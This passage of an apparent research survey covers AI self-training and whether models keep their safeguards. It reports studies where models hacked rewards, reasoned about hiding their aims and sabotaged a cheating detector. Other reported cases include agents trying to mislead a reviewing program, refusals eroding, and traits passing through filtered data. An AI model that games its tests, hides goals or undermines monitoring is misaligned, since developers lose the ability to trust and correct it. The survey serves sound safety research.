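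People can also contribute problems without answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion weights a set of unsolved theorems and had it invent easier problems that might help with them. Lean checked the proofs. The same model also scored each invented problem for its relevance to an unsolved theorem and for how clean and natural it was. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the level where their best ordinary reinforcement-learning run had stopped improving. After 200 rounds, it had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion weights given four attempts at each. The smaller model had trained with those theorems as its targets, so this doesn't mean it is better at mathematics overall. But the result suggests that a little human direction can keep self-play useful for much longer, provided a reliable checker verifies the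 answers.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study material

A model can also write notes about new information and train on them. In SEAL, from researchers at MIT, these notes are called "self-edits". They contain new training material and can specify training settings. The model writes several self-edits, briefly updates its weights with each one, and is trained to write more like those that improve its test results. SEAL is at the third of the four degrees of self-training.

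The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* reports that SEAL brought Qwen2.5-7B to 47% on a text comprehension task, while the comparison method reached 33.5%. The model read passages, wrote down what followed from them, and trained on its own notes, which were slightly more useful than notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose data-processing methods and training settings from a fixed list and reached 72.5% on a set of reasoning tasks, up from 20% without prior training.

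SEAL still depends on an outside check, because testing whether a self-edit helped requires questions with known answers. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing many edits is slow.

The larger problem is that the model forgets. As it studied new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones fell with each update. A reward that measures only what the model has just learned does not penalize forgetting. The obvious remedy is to include old material in every update and test the model on it, much as accumulating real data limits model collapse. But each update then takes more computation as the model learns more.

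## Does a model keep its values and safeguards when it trains itself?

Self-training can make a model lose its safeguards, just as studying new passages can make it forget old ones. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, avoid scams and admit uncertainty, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve these behaviours. In several experiments, models that trained themselves got better at mathematics or programming but also became more willing to help with harmful requests. In other experiments, models kept their safeguards, and self-training can make a model safer if it rewards safe behaviour directly.

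### How a reward for success changes other behaviour

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out when training on success should affect safety. They treat a model as choosing among several ways of responding to a request. Each way *r* has a success rate *g*(*r*) and a safety rate *s*(*r*). Under the same objective as in the majority-voting analysis, with a penalty of strength *β*, training multiplies the probability of each way by

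*w*(*r*) = *e*<sup>*g*(*r*)/*β*</sup>

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It follows that the model's average safety changes by

Cov(*s*, *w*) / (average of *w*)

The covariance on top is positive if the safer ways of responding tend to succeed more often, and negative if they tend to succeed less often.

Suppose an agent asks the user before taking risky steps in half of its attempts. When it asks, it is always safe and completes 40% of its tasks. When it doesn't ask, it is safe half the time and completes 60%. If the reward depends only on task completion, training with *β* = 0.1 raises the share of attempts in which it doesn't ask from 50% to 88%, and average safety falls from 75% to 56%. With the same reward, safety would stay at 75% if asking made no difference to task completion.

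Mathematics training can change how a model responds to a request for malicious software, because the model uses the same weights for every request. The formula misses this effect because it treats each request separately. It predicts that answers to harmful requests will stay the same, since mathematics training gives no reward for them. Only experiments can show how often mathematics training changes those answers.

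### Refusals wear away

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which a model writes and solves its own programming problems. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, and how often the programming models refused to write malicious software.

| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) | Refusals of malicious code (160) |
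|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

A drop of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be due to chance, but the drops on SALAD-Bench are too large and too consistent to be chance. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps with the two 7-billion-weight models, testing them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, with no single harmful update. Safety also declined even when the training data the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful.

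These models already had weak safeguards before self-training, since none started above 71% on HarmBench. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, ran a more realistic test on three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a self-training method for mathematics. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero had a similar effect, and most of the loss came in the first 200 steps.

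Self-training can weaken the safeguards on what a model does as well as on what it says. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, a 7-billion-weight model that operates a computer and generates its own practice tasks. After self-training, it carried out unsafe actions in 55.3% of the test scenarios, up from 39.5%. In scenarios with phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

Extra safety training after self-training only partly repaired the damage. Shao and colleagues used it to raise one Absolute Zero model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by using a second model to penalise unsafe outputs during self-training. This reduced the loss, but also reduced the gains in ability.

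Protecting part of the network worked better. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found a small group, under 2% of the total, that made refusals more likely. Switching this group off in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing a random group of the same size had no consistent effect. They then added a penalty for changing these features during self-training. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models gained about as much ability as without the penalty.

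This is promising, but the paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In a test on the Llama model, a strength of 0.5 kept refusals at only about 90%. For 0.8, Liu and colleagues report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still be a lot for a useful assistant.

Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety stayed the same or improved after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They tested models of 7 and 32 billion weights on about 1,400 harmful prompts before and after the training. The checkable rewards can't explain why the results differ from Absolute Zero's, because Absolute Zero also gets its rewards from running code. But Cho and colleagues trained their own models on a fixed set of school problems and stopped early, whereas Absolute Zero keeps inventing new problems. Neither group varied these factors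 one at a time, so we don't know which matters.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

An agent that saves notes on past work and consults them later can also become less cautious without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write strategies based on three rounds of software repairs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

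An agent's notes can make it less safe even when they describe nothing harmful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) attributes much of the loss of safety to notes about how to carry out tasks, which push an agent towards acting. Adding notes about past refusals made agents safer, but also made them refuse too many harmless requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how an agent can complete a task unsafely, save its method as a skill, and reuse it. *SEABench* (2026) finds that agents that modify themselves fail safety tests much more often than matching agents that don't. Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the problem, because the reasoning can look harmless while the fault lies in a tool that the agent saved earlier.

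This kind of change can also be sudden. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A model's refusals can weaken even when it solves its training tasks honestly, and the effects can be worse if it learns to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early with a success signal so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated in such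 ways.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with programming tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they had it work on the code for their own research project, which included a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They had not trained it to do either. They think this happened because cheating is associated with other bad behaviour in text written by people, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more likely to misbehave in other ways.

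After ordinary safety training on chat-like requests, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting (inoculation prompting). Inoculation prompting cut the wider misconduct by 75–90%, but the model still cheated on nearly every task, so it was no more reliable.

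The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where they worked. This possibility makes a verifier with loopholes more dangerous in self-training, because a model that learns to exploit them may also start to misbehave elsewhere while its score keeps rising.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that filtering training data can fail to remove unwanted traits. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although owls never appeared in its training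 data. Numbers from a model trained to misbehave also led its student to give some harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The filter fails because the numbers themselves are harmless. The trait shows up only as small shifts in which digits the model prefers, and those shifts affect the student because it started from the same weights. To see why, suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. One small step of training to match the teacher, with step size *η*, changes the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

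*δ* · (*ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*) = *η*|*Jδ*|² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore move partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or neither toward nor away from it, whatever the training data are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for small steps. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights, and in their experiments traits generally did not pass between unrelated models.

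Self-training always meets the condition of a shared starting model, because each version descends from the same weights. A model that trains on its own latest outputs already has whatever trait they carry, so the risk comes from training one version on another's outputs. Suppose a developer finds that a model became deceptive in round six and goes back to the clean version from round three. If the developer then trains that version on correct answers from round six, the deception could return. STaR similarly retrains the original model on answers from later versions.

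Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a common, efficient training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, traits passed on best with a moderate number of added weights, and not at all when they trained the whole model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

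The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. With one LoRA setting, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, this fell to 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

This makes subliminal learning a smaller worry for loops that update the whole model, but doesn't eliminate it. Many developers use LoRA, and a product may well keep the same system prompt in training and in use. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the effect by leaving out the tokens on which teacher and student make different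 predictions, but this requires a clean copy of the model to compare against.

### Constitutional AI: rewarding the intended behaviour

A model's own judgements can also make it safer, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a helpful model that would also assist with harmful requests, and wrote a short list of principles for it, called the constitution. They then trained it in two stages.

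1. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices trained a separate preference model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The model learned to be helpful from human labels, but its training used no human labels for harmfulness. Human raters still judged it less harmful than a model trained on such labels, and it was less evasive about sensitive questions. When trained for too long, it became harsh or added stock reassurances to its answers, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

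A model can't do well here by giving the same answer to everything, as it can in majority voting, because people wrote the principles and the model can't change them.

Anthropic still trains its models partly in this way. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Others reward safety directly through reinforcement learning. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety verifier checks each response, and the model earns a reward only if the response is both safe and helpful, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

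### Ten failures, mostly repaired with the models' own outputs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that self-generated data can improve a model's behaviour. AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults in models of about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included flattery, deception, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use outputs from themselves or any larger model, and 74% of their methods used text written by the model being trained.

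Three to five public tests measured each fault. A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

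For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in conversations where another model tried to provoke the fault. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

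Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which had received some initial safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training sets. The best one had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on the same kind of audit that produced this score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

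In these experiments, people chose the faults and the tests, and the agents only searched for remedies. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that eroded refusals in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

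### The limits of measuring safety

The good cases differ from the bad ones mostly in whether the training measured and rewarded the intended behaviour. Cho and colleagues found that safeguards can survive without this, but a developer who doesn't measure them can't know whether they have. Measuring refusals alone isn't enough, because a model can score well by refusing harmless requests too. In their work on the Opus model, Chen and colleagues rejected any training set that made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

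Nobody can reward a behaviour they haven't thought to measure or can't judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is a serious problem when AI agents do safety research. Much of that research involves questions with no clear test, so the results could contain mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a model that isn't safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

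Safety can also get worse while the measured rate of harm stays the same. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that edit the prompts and rules around a fixed model and keep an edit if it scores better on a batch of tasks. The agents had several overlapping safeguards. If two safeguards each independently block 99% of harmful actions, about one in 10,000 gets through. With only one of them, about one in 100 gets through, but a test with 20 harmful actions would usually still record no harm.

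Across 411 improvement loops, most of them controlled tests of deleting safeguards, So and colleagues found that removing a safeguard that backed up another caused almost no visible harm until they reused the same rules with a weaker model. In three further runs, an automatic prompt optimiser kept every safety rule word for word, yet two of the three resulting agents misused credentials when a weaker model ran them. Preventing the agent from editing the safety rules preserved the backup protection, as did switching off one safeguard at a time to test whether the rest still worked.

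## Are smaller models easier to bootstrap safely than very large ones?

Removing a safeguard from those agents did more visible harm when a weaker model ran them, so a smaller model isn't necessarily safer. Small models, here those with up to about 10 billion weights, are easier to supervise but harder to bootstrap. They often judge their own answers poorly and have trouble improving without help. But a developer can test them cheaply and have a stronger model grade them, while the strongest models have no stronger model to grade them.

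### Small models struggle to judge their own answers

Song and colleagues found that the smallest models they tested usually couldn't improve by filtering their own answers to math problems. For the 0.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, and for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the generation-verification gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking the model to judge its answers. All three models solved some of the problems but couldn't reliably pick out their correct answers.

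Llama 2 is on this list although it has 14 times as many weights as the other two. Song and colleagues rank models by the computing power used to pretrain them, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights. They conjecture that with the better verification methods, each tenfold increase in this computing power adds about the same amount to the relative gap (the share of the remaining shortfall that filtering removes), although the amount differs between model families.

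There is no sharp minimum size. In another of their comparisons, the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points by keeping the answers it rated most likely to be "Correct". The 1.5-billion-weight version gained 5.3 points, more than the versions with 7 billion (4.7) and 72 billion (2.4). Its gain rose to 7.7 points when it kept only answers that also got a high mark in a written assessment. The small model isn't necessarily a better judge, since the larger ones had less room to improve. But the results suggest that a small model can sometimes benefit from its own verdicts if the developer combines different ways of asking for them.

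Size mattered much more on an unfamiliar task. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution. These are the results for Qwen-2.

| Model size (weights) | Puzzles solved (%) | Gain from filtering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82 | 16.99 |

On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's share of right answers, from 8.8% to 25.8%. The largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1 models also gained. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains every number once, but a model must do this without a mistake. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku, and that the smaller ones lack the reasoning ability to compensate. The smaller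 models also produced very few right answers, which limits how much even a good filter could help.

### Models that edit their own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding form of self-improvement in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave four Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and asked each to improve at competition mathematics. A model could write code that changed the weights, inspect its own internal activity, and compare the edited and unedited versions on practice problems. It couldn't use any ordinary training procedure, so it had to work out every change by reasoning.

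All four models had the same visible fault of running past the 16,384-token limit on many answers. Nearly all the answers they finished were right. The table shows what each model did about the overruns, and the last column gives its accuracy on problems it never saw during the sessions.

| Model size (weights) | Tests it ran on its edits | Decision | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
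| 2 billion | 0 | Made no edit | – |
| 4 billion | 17 | Withdrew its edits | – |
| 9 billion | 18 | Submitted an edit | 47.5 → 0.0 |
| 27 billion, first session | 5 | Withdrew its edit | – |
| 27 billion, second session | 15 | Submitted an edit | 57.2 → 58.3 |

The 2-billion-weight model failed in nine in ten of its attempts to run code and concluded that it had no weights to edit. The next two sizes mostly added random noise to their weights. The edited 4-billion-weight model solved nothing in any test, but it kept adding edits until the end of the session, when it withdrew them all. The 27-billion-weight model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, then slightly weakened the pattern that distinguished them in one layer.

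Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the largest model and added an outside check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, a program tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't access. The model withdrew in five sessions, three times because it had found nothing worth keeping and twice because the check showed almost no gain. The three edits it submitted raised accuracy from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, although the first gain could be due to chance. The best edit changed a single setting by the same amount in 48 layers. It cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than better mathematics.

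The check was better at rejecting useless edits than at ranking good ones. It measured a gain of 2.5 points for both the weakest and the strongest of the three, but on new problems they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively. One reason may be that the check limited answers to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final evaluation.

These results are limited evidence about size, because all of the 27-billion-weight model's gains came from sessions with the 4,096-token limit, and the smaller models never had such a session. That limit made tests faster, so the model could run more of them. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27-billion-weight model didn't improve either. It withdrew its edit after finding that the edit didn't help on a broader set of problems. Each smaller model also had only one complete session on its own weights.

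Another experiment in the same study tested all four sizes under equal conditions. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of each model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero, and asked the undamaged model to repair it. The largest model found the damaged part and brought its copy back to 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the original. The other three copies stayed at zero. This is good evidence for an effect of size, but it comes from only one model family and one session per size.

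The experiments also don't show a loop that builds on itself, because each session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but the three submitted edits were separate attempts, and three such attempts come out in rising order one time in six by chance. If the best edit had come first, replacing it with a later one would have lowered accuracy.

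### Earlier training can matter more than size

Larger models don't always stay stable longer when they train on their own answers. In the majority-vote experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, with less than a fifth as many weights, lasted until about step 200. Another 1.5B model, already trained on reasoning written by the far larger DeepSeek-R1, didn't collapse during the run, and its votes gave the same reward as an answer key more than 80% of the time.

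Even within a family, the smaller model lasted longer. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights stayed stable well after the 4-billion-weight version had begun to fail, and a 3-billion-weight model based on Llama outlasted its 8-billion-weight counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models react more strongly to faulty rewards, but with only two such comparisons, this explanation is tentative. The pattern also complicates their proposal to use the time to collapse as a sign of how much a model would gain from training on true answers, because the smaller model would score higher in both pairs.

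A model that lasts longer does not necessarily learn more. He and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5-Math models by majority vote on 30 competition problems, then compared each model's single answers with a vote among 1,024 answers from the same model before this training. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored 48.9%, against 37.3% for the vote, and the one with 7 billion scored 68.1%, against 50.8%. The larger model therefore beat the vote by more, and both beat it by more than Shafayat and colleagues had found in a similar test.

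In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated why some models learn from poor rewards and others don't. They tested Qwen and Llama models under three conditions: very few training problems, wrong labels, and rewards based on the model's own outputs. In one comparison, the models trained on eight mathematics problems and were rewarded for correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept earning higher rewards for 170 steps, and its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 32.1 points. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which is twice as large, came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, when its score had risen by only 10.8 points.

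The Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen throughout training, but the reasoning behind their correct answers often didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning, measured before reinforcement learning, predicted which models would memorise their training problems instead of learning something they could use on other problems. STaR also produced correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them.

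Training Llama3.2-3B-Base on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning allowed it to learn in all three situations, where it had previously failed. Training it on final solutions to the same problems did not. More pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect but couldn't replace the worked reasoning. This is encouraging for small models, although someone or something has to supply good reasoning before the model can learn from its own.

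Preparation may not help much if a task is far beyond a small model. Rahman and colleagues couldn't use their 1.5- and 3-billion-weight models for a set of graph problems, because these models never found a right answer in 16 attempts. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model could start training on the problems, but it lost the advantage it had shown in mathematics and became vulnerable to wrong labels.

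### Why small models are easier to supervise

Developers can recover from mistakes more easily with a small model. Training takes less computing power, so it is easier to repeat a run, test many intermediate versions and go back to an earlier one. Researchers can also repeat experiments more often. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study of self-training and misconduct, Africa and Mani (2026) ran each experiment five times with models of 7 to 20 billion weights, but had enough computing power for only one run per experiment with models of 70 billion. A harmful effect that appears in one run out of five would be easy to miss at the larger size.

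A small model can also use a larger model to grade its answers. Song and colleagues had different Llama 2 and Qwen-2 models grade one another's answers, and found that filtering the same set of answers produced a larger gain when the grader was larger. This offers a way around a small model's poor self-judgement, although it isn't strictly bootstrapping, because the larger model supplies knowledge that the small one lacks.

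Developers can also use small models to test methods before applying them to larger ones. Song and colleagues found that about the same filter strictness worked best for most models, so a developer could choose the threshold using a small model. The remedies for unwanted behaviour that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on somewhat larger models, although the difference in size between a small model and a frontier one is probably much greater.

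Small models are still not safe by default. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the three models that lost many of their refusals all had 4 billion weights or fewer. Poor self-judgement can also undermine training that is meant to improve safety. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, where the original had used a model with about 52 billion weights. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 40.8% less often after training, but helpfulness fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed signs of collapse. The study attributes this to the poor quality of the outputs the small model learned from.

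### Do larger models cheat more?

A more capable model should be better at finding loopholes in a reward, but it should also be better at doing the task properly. Experiments have found both effects.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained programming models with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but under 10% on the complete ones. The hack rate reached 48% for Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights and 65% for the version with 14 billion.

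Before the 14-billion-weight model began to cheat regularly, it got better at judging whether a solution was right. It then learned to predict whether the tests would accept a solution, and finally to work out what the tests did not check. Scores for these abilities predicted later cheating even while the model still cheated rarely. A model needs the first ability to grade itself, so the better judgement that makes larger models easier to bootstrap may also help them tell when a wrong answer will pass.

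The second ability is close to an awareness of being tested. Beigi and colleagues report that larger models began to reason explicitly about the grader and how to satisfy it. The model mostly stopped cheating when they switched to a sound reward, but soon cheated again when they restored the flawed tests. Good behaviour under a sound check therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to exploit a flawed one.

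Other experiments found less reward hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger agents, though never zero. Honest but shallow work can cause this gap as well as deliberate cheating, so stronger agents may have a smaller gap partly because they write better software.

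*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that answer questions about images. Larger models hacked the reward less, but a reward based only on outcomes still steered training in the wrong direction at 32 billion weights. A better reward helped at every size. Even in the best case, with that reward, clean data and the largest model, the hacking rate was 11.9%.

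*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model size made little difference to how much models exploited a weak grader. Three Qwen2.5 models, the larger two with 14 and 32 billion weights, learned to answer medical questions while a fairly weak model graded them against written criteria. A panel of stronger models judged the larger models' answers to be better overall. But among the criteria that the grader newly credited, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

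A model's training history can matter as well as its size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which were built on the same base and are therefore the same size. R1-Zero, whose later training consisted of reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more on identical tasks. A developer therefore can't predict whether a model will cheat from its size alone.

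### Self-training can entrench misconduct

Those experiments all used rewards or tests from outside the model. Africa and Mani tested what happens when a model that already misbehaves trains on its own outputs. They first taught open models with 7 to 70 billion weights one of four faults, including reward hacking and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They then applied seven methods that use no human labels and make a model more consistent with itself, such as training it on its most confident answers or its own revisions.

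Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can make a fault more or less common, depending on whether faulty answers score higher or lower than the rest. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and those answers always score higher. If the model writes three answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it keeps a sycophantic answer is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten answers, it is 89%. If sycophantic answers always score lower, the chance with three answers is 0.2³, or under 1%, because all three would have to be sycophantic.

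Self-training usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani found that training on the model's own outputs, without selecting the best, explained much of the improvement. They suggest that such training weakens unstable faults and strengthens those a model shows consistently.

Self-training mostly reduced reward hacking in smaller models, but increased it by an average of 23.0% in the largest models, which had 70 billion weights. Perhaps the larger models had learned the fault more consistently. There were few runs at that size and no repeats, so the result may not replicate. It is still the most direct evidence here about size and safety in self-training, and a reason to doubt that a method proven safe on a small model will be safe on a larger one.

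### When the model outgrows its grader

The most capable model has no stronger model to grade it. One possible answer is weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The hope is that the labels make clear what the task is, and that the stronger model then uses its own knowledge to do it better than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

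(strong model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the teacher's labels and 90% when trained on true ones, training on the teacher's labels has recovered two thirds of the difference between 60% and 90%.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level performed close to GPT-3.5. Reaching that level required an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. This term is a mild form of the confidence rewards discussed earlier, and it can reinforce confident mistakes in the same way.

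A weak grader becomes less useful as the model it grades improves. When Song and colleagues kept the grader the same and gave it answers from larger models, filtering helped less. They suggest that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. They also considered saving computing power by using small models to grade large ones, but found no guarantee that filtering would help.

A stronger model also has less room to improve, which accounts for part of the decline. In the earlier worked example, a grader that approved 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones added 16.7 points for a model that was right half the time. At the same approval rates, the gain would be only 8.9 points for a model that is right 80% of the time. If the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing and the grader approved 70% of them, the gain would fall to about two points.

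A fixed grader can therefore stop being useful as self-training continues, even if it began stronger than the model it grades. A small model reaches that point later if its grader is a frontier model. For a frontier model, the remaining options are either checks that don't depend on a grader's ability, such as running code or checking a formal proof, or graders that improve along with the model and may share its blind spots.

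### Model collapse and the limits of the evidence

Size also affects model collapse, the damage done by training on earlier models' outputs. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this effect in simplified models and found that larger models can be damaged more, because they have more capacity to learn the faults in synthetic data. Once a model has more than enough weights to fit its training data exactly, making it larger may reduce the damage but doesn't remove it. With a very large dataset, a model may have to be extremely large to reach that point, so the theory doesn't establish whether a given frontier model has passed it.

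The experiments on language models stop well below frontier scale. The largest model had 8 billion weights in He and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, 27 billion in the weight-editing experiments, and 72 billion in the experiments by Song and colleagues. Only Africa and Mani tested how self-training affects misconduct at 70 billion weights, and they planted the faults in advance and ran each experiment once. None of these studies ran the same long self-training loop on small and frontier models while measuring both their abilities and their safeguards. Such a comparison would also need repeated runs at the largest size, where each run costs the most.

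## How well do AI agents do when they run the training themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the training procedure and the model only supplied material for it. An AI agent can also take over the procedure by choosing the data, writing the training code, running experiments and deciding which version to keep. Agents now do this well when people give them a working setup and a clear score to raise. In one public contest, an automated system came within a point of the best human entry. Agents do much worse when they have to build the setup themselves or when the research has no score, and they sometimes raise a score by cheating.

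### Agents that rewrite their own code

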